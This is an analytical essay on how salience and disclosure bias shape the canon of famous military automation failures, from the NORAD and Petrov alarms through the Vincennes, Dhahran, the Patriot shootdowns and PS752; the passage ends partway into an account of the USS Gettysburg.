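# Salience bias in the famous cases of military automation failure

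## What counts as an automation failure, and what a failure rate requires

Armed forces have relied on computers since the Cold War to watch for missile attacks and to help aim and fire air-defense weapons. A few failures of these systems are famous. In 1979 the computers of NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, falsely showed a mass missile raid. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged his own side's missile warning to be false. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy one. These cases and a handful of others form a canon that surveys, policy papers and books cite repeatedly.

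Whether the famous cases give a fair picture of automation failure depends partly on salience, which is how readily an event attracts attention and comes to mind. A destroyed airliner is more salient than a false radar contact that an officer correctly ignores. People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (psychologists call this availability), so they can treat a few vivid cases as representative of all the failures nobody has seen. Estimating how misleading those cases are requires a rough idea of how many failures there were in total, which depends on what counts as a failure.

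### What the machines do and where a person decides

Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how American early warning worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a rocket motor. Ground radars then tracked the missile itself, which provided a check based on a different physical effect. Computers processed the data and passed the results to four command posts, where duty officers assessed them. If the data were ambiguous or suggested a threat, the officers held a Missile Display Conference, the lowest level of call. If the NORAD commander thought the threat might be real, a Threat Assessment Conference followed and brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened the third level, which would bring in the president.

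So detection and message-passing are automatic, and judgment is human, or mostly human. Until the false alerts of June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, had very little to decide, because the instructions were to alert the bomber force on *any* indication of missile attack. After those alerts, the officer had new instructions to compare NORAD's data with what came directly from the sensors.

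Ships have less time to respond. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, works: radar detects an object, computers merge data from several sensors into one track, operators select a weapon, and the system calculates when to fire and where to intercept. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun for the last seconds before impact, leaves less to the crew. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) explains that the Navy wanted automated responses faster than human reaction. In automatic mode, the computer identifies the threat, fires, and checks whether it has destroyed the target. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator fires.

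Patriot, a truck-mounted battery of radar, control station and launchers, has a similar switch. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes, the computer first classifies the object on the screen, and the operator then has to decide whether to believe the classification.

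The two modes may also differ less in practice than they do by definition. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, surveyed 28 air-defense systems and argue that when an engagement runs at machine speed, a human's power to approve it is reduced to a brief chance to veto it. Hawley goes further and treats any automated system with a badly trained crew as fully automated in effect. If that is right, a weapon's official mode is a poor guide to whether the human or the machine made a given mistake.

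### Four kinds of failure

An automation failure is an event in which an automated function, or the way people were led to use it, contributed to a wrong military action or a false warning. Holding fire when a real missile is incoming counts as a wrong action. The definition is deliberately wide and covers at least four different kinds of failure.

The simplest kind of automation failure is a fault in software or hardware. NORAD used to constantly send its command posts filler messages to show that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On June 3, 1980, a faulty circuit began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Strategic Air Command's display showed two incoming submarine-launched missiles, then more, and bomber crews started their engines. Hart and Goldwater found that the command posts recognized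 the data as false within minutes, because the sensors showed nothing and the numbers differed from post to post.

In a sensor misreading, something harmless looks like a missile, even though every component may be working. The National Security Archive records that in 1960 a warning radar in Greenland produced a false warning after picking up echoes from the moon. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo detected a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and generated a false report of a launch and an impact. This kind of error is hard to engineer away because a satellite sensitive enough to detect every launch will also detect other sources of heat.

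In other cases, the interface misleads the operator. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, groups the collision with smaller cases, such as drone crashes that resulted from too little visual contrast between buttons. It also repeats Hawley's recollection of an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings.

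Finally, people can use a system in conditions its designers did not plan for. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the system ran. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost about one part in a million when it converted the count for calculations. The designers had expected Patriot to run for a few hours in one place and then move on, but this battery had been running for more than 100 hours. After eight hours the error was 0.0275 seconds, which shifted the patch of sky where the radar looked for its target by 55 meters. After about 20 hours the target fell outside the patch, and after 100 hours the shift was 687 meters. Restarting the system,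 which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

Real cases do not fit neatly into one category. GAO correctly called Dhahran a software problem, but rebooting the battery every few hours would have prevented the failure. The 1979 NORAD alarm is harder to classify. Hart and Goldwater attributed it to simulated data that someone had inadvertently introduced into the live computer system. It probably belongs with use outside design conditions, though the fit is poor, since the cause they describe is neither a broken part nor a sensor error.

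### How the definition changes the count

Hart and Goldwater list four Threat Assessment Conferences for 1979 and 1980. The causes were the rocket body in October, the simulated data in November, a Soviet training launch of four real missiles in March (one of which appeared to threaten an unusual area), and the bad circuit on June 3. The list does not include a fifth episode on June 6, when NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault by rerunning its system in the same configuration, and bomber crews started their engines again.

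The number of failures depends on what is counted, even though the facts of what happened are not in dispute. Counting Threat Assessment Conferences gives four. Counting episodes with a false indication of attack also gives four, but that set leaves out the March launch and includes June 6. Counting broken components gives one, while counting every lower-level conference called over a possible threat would give well over a hundred. Zero is also defensible. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because the people in it caught the machine's error.

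*Machine Failing* identifies the same ambiguity in accident investigations. On a narrow definition, software fails only when the code does not meet its performance requirements, which is how the Navy's report on the McCain could find that the software had performed flawlessly. On a broader definition, software that meets its specification can still fail if its users cannot tell what it is doing. An investigator who uses the narrow definition will classify most interface cases as human error, so a later search for automation failures will miss them.

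Official definitions also differ, most of all for incidents in which nobody is hurt. Suppose an air-defense battery's computer classifies a friendly jet as an incoming missile, and the operator stops the engagement with two seconds to spare.

- Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US directive on autonomy in weapons, this is a "failure", a term broad enough to take in human error, jamming, decoys and surprises on the battlefield. It is not an "unintended engagement", because nobody used force.
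- In the vocabulary of UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, it is a failure but not an accident, since accidents must harm people.
- Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 375 Chapter 16* it is a near miss. "Incident" there means damage to property, and "accident" means injury, ill health or death.
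- For the AI Incident Database, a public collection, it would be an incident if an AI system was involved, because near harm counts. For AIAAIC, another public collection, it would become an incident only once the event was public. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) sets the two definitions side by side.

Under the AIAAIC rule, a secret failure is not an incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) reports that the OECD has found the same disagreements across regulations and databases over whether near misses qualify and whether anyone must actually be harmed. In July 2026, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* observed that "autonomous weapons" also had no settled meaning, with an update of the US directive still pending.

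The plainest usage is enough for counting. An incident is one event of failure, with a date and a place, whether or not it did any harm. A near miss is a failure that could have caused serious harm but did not. (In a study of near-miss reporting for the Department of Defense, Nana, Schleeter and colleagues (2025) also admit events with minor consequences, which the British definition excludes.)

### Why a list of incidents gives no rate

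Suppose two navies each have three mistaken shootings on record, but one has fought 300 engagements and the other 30,000. The first navy errs once in 100 engagements and the second once in 10,000. A list of incidents doesn't show this difference because it omits exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred. Exposure might be measured in flight hours, engagements, or radar tracks processed. The base rate is the number of failures divided by exposure.

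A failure rate depends about as much on the choice of exposure as on the definition of failure. Hawley divides the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003 by 11 engagements, which gives 18 percent. Dividing the same two errors by every track the batteries processed in the war would give a far smaller figure. Both figures would be correct, but the first bears on how far to trust the system once it is firing, and the second on how often it fires on a friendly aircraft it is tracking.

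The numerator, the number of failures, is no easier to establish. NASA runs a mature system for confidential reports of errors and close calls in US civil aviation, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) notes that NASA itself warns against using the reports to derive a total frequency or a stable trend. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports could mean more errors or only a greater willingness to report them.

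*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) expresses the chance of harm as the chance that the system fails multiplied by the chance that a failure leads to harm. A list of disasters reflects only the product. Ten disasters could come from a system that rarely fails but has nobody placed to catch the error, or from one that fails often but has an alert crew, and the remedies would be different. Separating the two probabilities requires tests with known error rates, or logs of failures that someone caught in time.

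Such logs exist only if somebody decides to keep them. In the Gulf War, American commanders chose not to use the portable data recorders available for their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them. According to GAO, Israeli data revealed the drifting clock two weeks before Dhahran.

When the logs are missing, one can still estimate the total number of incidents by assuming what fraction went unreported. If that fraction is *u*, then *n* reported incidents imply *n*/(1 − *u*) in total. Twenty reports mean 40 incidents if half went unreported, and 2,000 if 99 percent did. The formula is simple, but *u* is hard to determine.

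### Two filters

Hidden failures usually differ from known ones, because some kinds of failure are more likely to become known than others. This difference makes the hidden failures matter more. The following example uses invented numbers for a fictional military.

Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 10 are severe and 990 minor. The first filter is disclosure. A severe failure becomes public with probability 0.8, since deaths are hard to hide, and a minor one with probability 0.01. The second filter is retelling. Authors pick up a disclosed severe failure with probability 0.5 and a disclosed minor one with probability 0.01. The expected numbers are:

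| | Severe | Minor | Total | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 10 | 990 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Disclosed | 8 | 9.9 | 17.9 | 45% |
| Retold | 4 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 98% |

About four cases pass both filters, and nearly all of them are severe, although severe failures are 1 percent of the total. This can happen without anyone lying. A severe failure is 80 times as likely as a minor one to pass the first filter, disclosure, which still leaves slightly more minor failures than severe ones. It is then 50 times as likely to pass the second filter, which makes it 4,000 times as likely to pass both.

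The number of retold cases is a poor guide to the total number of failures. If the 10 severe failures and all the probabilities stay the same and only the number of minor failures changes, the expected number of retold cases is 4.0 with 100 failures in all, 4.1 with 1,000, and 5.0 with 10,000. A reader who knew only the retold cases could hardly tell these totals apart. The expected number of disclosed failures varies much more, at roughly 9, 18 and 108. A fuller list of publicly known failures would therefore help in estimating the total, though this would still require some estimate of the disclosure probabilities.

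## Which incidents are retold, and which are left out

A good way to identify the famous failures is to take works that survey the risks of military automation and count the incidents they rely on. This is better than listing failures from memory, because that list would have the bias that needs measuring.

The count below covers seven works. Each is in English and discusses the safety of automated military systems in general. That rule leaves out studies of one incident or one weapon, such as GAO's report on Dhahran and Hawley's *Patriot Wars*. Three of the seven have already come up: UNIDIR's paper on accidents, the air-defense study by Bode and Watts, and *Machine Failing*. The other four are:

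- Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, asks how much more damage a weapon could do if no human approved each target.
- Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, argues that officers must stay willing to doubt their machines.
- Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, study automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system.
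- Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* is a commentary by the journalist Kelsey Atherton on the new kinds of mistake that automation brings.

An incident counts as a main example if a work gives it its own section, or recounts it and later returns to it as evidence. A single mention in a list does not count. The Patriot friendly-fire episodes of 2003 count as one incident because most of the works discuss them together.

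| Work | Main military examples |
|---|---|
| Scharre | Patriot 2003, Petrov 1983 |
| UNIDIR | None |
| Kania | Petrov 1983, Vincennes 1988, Patriot 2003 |
| Bode and Watts | Vincennes 1988, Patriot 2003, flight MH17 2014, flight PS752 2020 |
| Brookings | Patriot 2003 |
| *Machine Failing* | Vincennes 1988, Dhahran 1991, Patriot 2003, McCain 2017 |
| Kahn and colleagues | Vincennes 1988, Patriot 2003 |

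UNIDIR argues from civilian disasters, such as the Chernobyl meltdown and the loss of two space shuttles. The other six works use seven incidents between them, for a total of 16 appearances.

| Incident | Operator | System | Deaths | Kind of failure | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov alarm, 1983 | Soviet Union | Missile-warning satellites | 0 | Sensor misreading | 2 |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | United States | Aegis | 290 | Misleading interface (disputed) | 4 |
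| Dhahran, 1991 | United States | Patriot | 28 | Software fault, exposed by unplanned use | 1 |
| Patriot friendly fire, 2003 | United States | Patriot | 3 | Misclassified aircraft and a false missile track | 6 |
| Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, 2014 | A Russian-supplied crew in eastern Ukraine | Buk missile | 298 | Unclear | 1 |
| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | United States | Touch-screen steering | 10 | Misleading interface | 1 |
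| Ukraine International Airlines flight PS752, 2020 | Iran | Tor-M1 missile | 176 | Misaligned radar, then misidentification | 1 |

### Mostly American, but not mostly Cold War

The canon does look mostly American. American systems account for four of the seven incidents and 12 of the 16 appearances.

Cold War incidents account for fewer than half of the 16 appearances in these works. The Petrov alarm and the Vincennes, the only two cases clearly from that period, make up six, and adding Dhahran, which came ten months before the Soviet Union dissolved, makes seven. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 appear most often, by a clear margin, and the McCain collision is later still. The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980, though famous, come up only in passing.

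The result on dates is fragile, though. Adding one survey of nuclear close calls to the sample, with five Cold War alarms as its main examples, would give the Cold War a narrow majority of 11 appearances out of 21. One such survey, a Chatham House report that lists 13 nuclear near misses between 1962 and 2002, is Scharre's source for the NORAD alarms. So the claim is probably true of writing about nuclear warning and false of writing about automated weapons, and people who talk about "the" famous cases often mix the two.

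The American majority is more robust, but it partly reflects where the works come from. Five of the seven come from American institutions or journals and supply 12 of the 16 appearances. Ten of those 12 are American incidents, and the other two are both Petrov. Of the two works from European institutions, UNIDIR uses no military case, and Bode and Watts use two American cases and two foreign ones. *Machine Failing* explains that it would ideally have included cases from outside the United States, but the research required people to interview and archives to read.

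These reasons are practical and have little to do with where failures happen. According to Bode and Watts, at least 89 militaries use air-defense systems. The air-defense failures in the table involve only three operators.

The seven works are also not independent judgments. Scharre and Kania were both affiliated with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank that also published Hawley's account of Patriot, and *Machine Failing* quotes Scharre on the Patriot shootdowns. The sample is not random and leaves out everything written in Russian, Chinese or Persian. It includes nothing later than 2024, so it can't show whether newer writing has shifted to newer incidents.

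The works disagree on basic facts even in cases that are often retold. Brookings says a Patriot shot down the British Tornado on March 22, *Machine Failing* says March 23, and Scharre says March 24. That discrepancy is harmless, but the disagreement over the Vincennes matters more.

### What happened aboard the Vincennes

Kania writes that the Aegis system on the Vincennes incorrectly identified an airliner as a fighter jet, and that the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it. Kahn and colleagues use the same case as an example of bias *against* automation. They write that Aegis worked correctly and the crew failed to take in the information it gave them. The official investigation mostly supports Kahn and colleagues.

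On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was in the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian territorial waters. It had gone to investigate reports that Revolutionary Guard speedboats were attacking merchant ships, and it was soon fighting Iranian vessels. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. Intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, the USS Stark.

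Then Iran Air flight 655 took off and headed toward the ship. The radar operators mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending as it approached, as an attacking aircraft might. About four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, the ship's officers decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane and killed all 290 people aboard.

The Navy's investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied the crew with accurate altitude data. The plane was climbing, as an airliner would after takeoff. Investigators and congressional hearings put the error down mainly to people under stress, and in particular to "scenario fulfillment", in which a crew that expects an attack misreads or ignores whatever doesn't fit. (Kahn and colleagues go a little further and write that Aegis identified the plane as civilian. The finding that *Machine Failing* reports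 is about altitude.)

*Machine Failing* collects three possible explanations for why several trained people looked at correct data for a climbing plane and said that it was descending. All three involve the interface.

One explanation is that the display made the trend hard to see. It showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, or how fast. To work that out during a battle, operators had to compare readings from different times in their heads or on a scratch pad. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system. In the mid-1970s he pushed for a rate-of-change indicator and remembers screaming at a boss about it, but RCA left it out.

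The operators may instead have read the wrong number. The plane's range was falling as it came closer, and someone could have mistaken that for a falling altitude.

The last explanation rests on a reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway. Aegis gives each aircraft a track number. The Vincennes had labeled the airliner 4474, while a nearby American ship, the USS Sides, had labeled it 4131. The computers may have merged the two tracks under the second number without alerting anyone, and then given 4474 to a US Navy plane that was landing on an aircraft carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, when someone on the Vincennes asked what 4474 was doing, the correct answer was that it was descending, because the number now referred to the Navy plane.

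These explanations call for different remedies. A rate-of-change indicator would have helped an operator who misjudged the trend or misread the range. If Dotterway is right, the indicator would have made things worse, because for track 4474 it would have correctly shown the Navy plane descending. The remedy for that error is an alert when the computer reassigns a track number. "The interface was bad" is a reasonable summary of the evidence, but it doesn't identify which error occurred.

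The evidence against the designers includes Jaffe's account, which is the memory of someone who lost the argument. The way RCA developed the software supports his account, though the description of that process is also his. He says RCA sent the Navy a document listing the requirements, and the Navy came back for a single meeting of a few hours. GAO also criticized the testing of Aegis, which RCA had done partly at a land site in NewJersey, without firing missiles. Tests at sea were predictable enough for crews to work out roughly where and when a threat would appear. GAO published its findings three weeks after the shootdown but had finished its interviews by March 1988, so hindsight can't explain them. The findings concern the quality of the tests and don't show that a missing indicator caused this particular error.

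The official report can't settle the matter because it hardly covers design. In 153 pages, it refers to the ship's captain, Will Rogers III, more than 70 times and never mentions RCA. *Machine Failing* argues that this is typical because military operators usually staff accident investigation boards and prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials.

The other side's evidence also has problems. To show that the Navy taught its crews to be skeptical of Aegis, Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shootdown. According to the manual, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might malfunction, and if time was short and no correct reply came back, the crew had to assume that the contact was an enemy. That kind of skepticism would make another such shootdown more likely.

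Individual crew members mattered too. According to a *Newsweek* investigation, an officer responsible for directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and used the screen as a place to stick notes. This fits badly with the claim that the crew trusted its machine too much. On the evidence, the Vincennes is an automation failure only under the broader definition. Kania cites it as a case of blind trust, but it is a poor example of that and a good example of problems with display design.

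### Dhahran and the McCain

The engineers had already found the timing error behind the Dhahran deaths and written a correction. *Machine Failing* reports that they gave the update low priority because they doubted that any battery would run for so long without a restart. According to GAO, the corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud hit the barracks.

Dhahran is also the only one of the seven incidents in which the system failed to act. In the others, people or machines fired at the wrong thing, raised a false alarm, or hit a ship. Missed interceptions are probably much more common than the table suggests. When an air-defense system misses a real missile, people naturally conclude that the enemy's attack succeeded, and nobody looks for a software error unless there are logs to search.

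The McCain collision began with a decision to use less automation. The destroyer had a computerized steering and navigation system, with touch screens in place of mechanical throttles. Its commander had not understood some of the automated functions during sea trials and had got used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards. About an hour before the collision on August 21, 2017, the commander switched to that mode again. This allowed crew members at different stations to take over the steering, and the crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The ship turned sharply to port and struck the tanker Alnic MC.

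The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the touch-screen design had made the operators' errors more likely. It also found that the bridge crew were acutely fatigued, and other investigators pointed to poor training. Sailors had already noticed problems with the interface, and operators told the Navy that they regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The Navy surveyed its crews after the collision and found that they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. In 2019 it announced that it would add physical throttles.

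Only *Machine Failing* uses the McCain collision as a main example, although ten people died and the investigation was public. The other works probably give it less attention because they are mostly about weapons, or warnings that could lead to their use, and the McCain case involved a steering system. Automation that moves ships, plans flights or manages supplies can also kill people, but this literature rarely covers such cases.

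### Public cases that the surveys mostly skip

Some foreign incidents made international news but are rarely cited in this literature. Three are worth checking individually, because writers may have overlooked a good case or left it out because it was never a good one.

The best example of the three is Iran's downing of flight PS752. On January 8, 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, its air defenses were expecting retaliation. A Tor-M1 battery near Tehran fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left the city's airport, killing all 176 people aboard. According to Iran's civil aviation authority, the crew had not realigned the radar after moving the battery, so the system reported the plane's direction wrongly by more than 100 degrees, and an airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be flying toward it. The operator couldn't reach the command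 center and fired without permission.

If that account is true, PS752 is as instructive as any of the famous cases. Because of a setup error that it apparently did not flag, the system gave false information to an isolated operator, who had seconds to decide and believed it. Brookings notes that the Patriot battery involved in the British Tornado case in 2003 was also missing its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. But the account of PS752 is hard to verify. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up its own forensic team, which found no evidence that the attack was premeditated but complained that Iran had not provided the evidence to support its explanation.

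The South African case is weaker. On October 12, 2007, during an exercise at the army's training center at Lohatla, a computer-assisted 35-millimeter anti-aircraft gun swung out of control and fired along the line of neighboring guns, killing nine soldiers. Early press stories described the gun as a robot that had turned on its crew, and some speculated about a software fault. South African officials later blamed a small pin that had broken inside the gun's aiming mechanism. On that explanation, the accident barely qualifies as an automation failure, because a powered gun with no computer could have done the same thing. A writer who knew the official explanation would have good reason to leave Lohatla out.

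India's accidental missile launch is harder to classify. On March 9, 2022, a BrahMos cruise missile took off from India and came down more than 100 kilometers inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and hurt nobody, but both countries have nuclear weapons, so it was a near miss. India first attributed the launch to a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. Five months later, its air force dismissed three officers for not following standard procedures. Neither explanation makes clear what part, if any, an automated function played.

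Timing explains some of the neglect. The works from 2016 and 2018 could not have used PS752, and only one of the four that could have used it did. Only the newest works could have used the BrahMos launch. Lohatla is the only one of the three incidents that happened before all seven works, and none of them uses it as a main example.

All three cases are foreign, and in each one outsiders have had little chance to question the crew or examine the equipment. The government that owned the weapon gave a short explanation of the failure, such as a broken pin, a radar nobody had realigned, or officers who ignored procedures. The Navy also investigated itself after the Vincennes and blamed its people. But Congress then held hearings, journalists found members of the crew, and an engineer who had worked on Aegis described the arguments over its design. Those later inquiries produced almost everything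 that makes the Vincennes useful as a case about automation.

MH17 is a partial exception. Dutch investigators and courts examined the shootdown for years and established that a Buk missile hit the plane and where it came from, but they never got a public account from the crew that fired it. It is therefore unclear what the crew's display showed, or whether automation contributed.

### Starting from a list of weapons

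Bode and Watts offer a way to choose cases that depends less on which disasters come to mind. They first catalogued 28 air-defense systems, which at least 60 states in total have operated. Eleven are short-range systems that protect a ship or base at the last moment, 11 defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. The systems come from the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, South Korea and several European countries. Each entry covers the system's history, upgrades and automated functions and, where data exist, its response time and how many targets it can track at once.

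A catalogue like this includes systems that a list of famous accidents would leave out. One is Goalkeeper, a gun that defends ships at short range, which has no famous accident. Readers who find it among the catalogue's 28 systems, with 63 sold by one estimate, may naturally ask whether it has ever fired at the wrong thing. Bode and Watts also deliberately included Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which campaigners against autonomous weapons had described as unproblematic.

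The method only partly avoids the old bias. Bode and Watts also chose some systems because of high-profile airliner disasters: Aegis for the Vincennes, the Buk for MH17 and the Tor-M1 for PS752. They then studied human control in detail in those three systems and Patriot, all of which had shot down aircraft by mistake. Selection on the outcome, or studying only cases in which the event of interest happened, suits their purpose of finding out how human control breaks down. But it can't show what distinguishes these four systems from the other 24, since the same problems of speed, complexity and overtrust might be just as common in systems with no known disaster.

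Four out of 28 also does not mean that 14 percent of air-defense systems fail. The choice of systems inflates the numerator, and the catalogue's only indication of how much the systems were used is sales figures, such as about 850 Phalanx guns and 300 Crotale missile systems.

The sources are also uneven. Bode and Watts worked from press releases, manufacturers' marketing, news stories and think-tank reports, and they warn that ministries and manufacturers are unlikely to publicize failed tests. They often couldn't tell which rules governed a weapon's use, so a system with an automatic mode may seldom have been used in that mode. They left out a few systems for lack of information, including the A-135 ballistic missile defense system. They found almost nothing public about what it automates.

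## How the famous incidents became public

Most of the famous failures became public because they killed people where outsiders were bound to notice. Hardly any came to light by chance, though the governments involved would mostly have preferred silence.

### Routes to disclosure

When a failure kills foreigners or civilians, other governments, airlines and families want an explanation. Outsiders may also see the failure or find the wreckage. Insiders sometimes talk to a journalist, or describe what happened after leaving their posts. Legislatures hold inquiries, armed forces publish their own findings, and archives eventually release secret papers.

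News of an event often comes out by one of these routes and the explanation by another, sometimes years later. This gap affects counts of automation failures, because an event can be world news without appearing on anyone's list of them.

| Incident | What made the event public | Where the explanation came from |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov alarm, 1983 | A former commander's disclosure | The commander, Petrov's interviews and outside analysts |
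| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 deaths on a foreign airliner | The Navy, Congress, journalists and an engineer |
| Dhahran, 1991 | 28 deaths in a missile strike | GAO, which works for Congress |
| Patriot friendly fire, 2003 | Three deaths, two of them British | Official inquiries and an Army psychologist |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | 298 deaths on a foreign airliner | Dutch investigators and courts (only in part) |
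| USS John S. McCain, 2017 | Ten deaths in a collision with a civilian tanker | The Navy and a civilian safety agency |
| Flight PS752, 2020 | 176 deaths on a foreign airliner | Iran's civil aviation authority |

In six of the seven cases, the dead and the wreckage made the event public almost at once. Governments could delay admitting responsibility, but not for long. Iran denied for three days that it had shot down flight PS752, then admitted it. The exception was the Petrov alarm, which left no dead or wreckage. Much of the public detail about the NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 comes from Hart and Goldwater's inquiry for the Senate.

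None of the seven incidents first became public through a leak or declassified papers. Both routes tend to be slow. The National Security Archive dates the first exposé of Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983, to a *Sunday Telegraph* article almost five years later. Papers took much longer. In 2018, the National Security Archive (2018) published a secret speech in which Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, made detecting preparations for a nuclear strike the agency's main task. The text came from the KGB archives in Ukraine, which Moscow no longer controlled. Able Archer was not an automation failure, but these delays give some idea of how long a secret failure might take to become public by either route.

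Chance played a larger part in making the explanations public than in making the incidents known. Israeli data recorders revealed the Patriot's drifting clock, and the dispute over the Aegis display became public because an engineer was willing to talk about it long afterwards. Without them, both incidents would still be well known, but people might think Dhahran was just a successful Scud attack and the Vincennes incident was only a crew's mistake.

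### The alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on September 26, 1983, an alarm went off in Serpukhov-15, a secret bunker south of Moscow where the Soviet Union monitored its missile-warning satellites. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a software engineer who spent most of his time refining the system's programs, was in command. The satellites, named Oko ("eye"), had entered service in late 1982, before the system was fully ready. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), one satellite reported a missile launch from Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, and then four more. Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real.

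Stanislav Petrov decided that the missile warning was a false alarm. He had learned in briefings to expect a massive American first strike, and five missiles could do little damage. He also recalled that the ground radars, which detect missiles rising above the horizon, showed nothing.

The designers of the Soviet satellites had tried to prevent this kind of error. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that American satellites looked down at the Earth's whole surface, while Soviet ones looked at its edge, where a missile that had climbed five or ten miles would stand out against black space. Sunlight reflected from clouds would have to pass through a lot of atmosphere to reach the sensor, which should have weakened the light. But near the equinox, the sun, the satellite and the Montana missile fields could line up so that high clouds acted as mirrors.

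This explanation is an inference, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) call it a guess in *False alarm, nuclear danger*. They drew a line from the satellite on watch, which was almost 32,000 kilometers up, through Malmstrom and out into space, and found that it met the sun at the moment of the alarm. They also assume that there were high clouds over Montana that night, which the explanation requires. They note in support that the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit the next year, so that it would always have a second view of the same fields. Later writers have left out this uncertainty. Russia Matters states as fact that sunlight reflected from cloud tops caused the alarm. That may well be right, and Soviet investigators may have reached the same conclusion, but Russia Matters cites no Soviet document for it.

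The alarm stayed secret until the early 1990s, when Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defense forces when it happened, disclosed it. Most of what people now know about that night comes from interviews Petrov later gave to journalists. The evidence is very uneven, and some parts of the story rest on a single witness.

That a serious false alarm took place is fairly secure. Votintsev had no obvious reason to invent an embarrassing failure in his own forces. A semi-official Russian history also mentions the alarm, along with a stern conversation between the minister of defense and the system's chief designer. (It puts the episode in July 1983, which may be a slip.)

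Almost everything known about what happened inside the bunker comes from Petrov's memory, and accounts based on it differ on whether he kept the alert from his superiors. Forden writes that Petrov refused to pass it on. In Russia Matters' version, the system had already sent the alerts to the General Staff automatically. Forden and colleagues think this is possible, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information. If so, Petrov told people who already had the warning that it was false, which may have been harder than withholding it.

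A log kept during the alarm could settle this, but Petrov did not write down the details as they happened. He recalled that Votintsev praised him at first, and that investigators then pressed him about the missing notes. According to press accounts relayed by the National Security Archive, Petrov was eventually reprimanded for errors in the logbook rather than for his handling of the alert.

The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war has the least support. Soviet forces at the time planned mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate, and at least three layers of command above the bunker would have assessed the warning. Even if everyone had believed the alarm, the most likely response was a preliminary order to ready the forces. A launch would probably have had to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Forden, however, thinks the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake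 if the sunlight had triggered false warnings of hundreds of missiles instead of five. In a 2004 interview, Petrov said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism.

In the same interview, he said officials had kept silent because rewarding him would have meant admitting that the system had failed and blaming people for it, probably including the influential scientists who designed it. He also believed the investigators wanted to make him the scapegoat so that they could attribute the alarm to human error. This is one man's account of people who had treated him badly, but American accident reports show a similar tendency to blame the crew.

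### USS Gettysburg

The US Navy disclosed a more recent failure in two stages, almost a year apart. On the night of December 21–22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had just struck Houthi targets in Yemen and had spent hours defending itself against drones and cruise missiles. As the carrier's jets returned, the Gettysburg mistook two of them for threats and fired a missile at each within about a minute.

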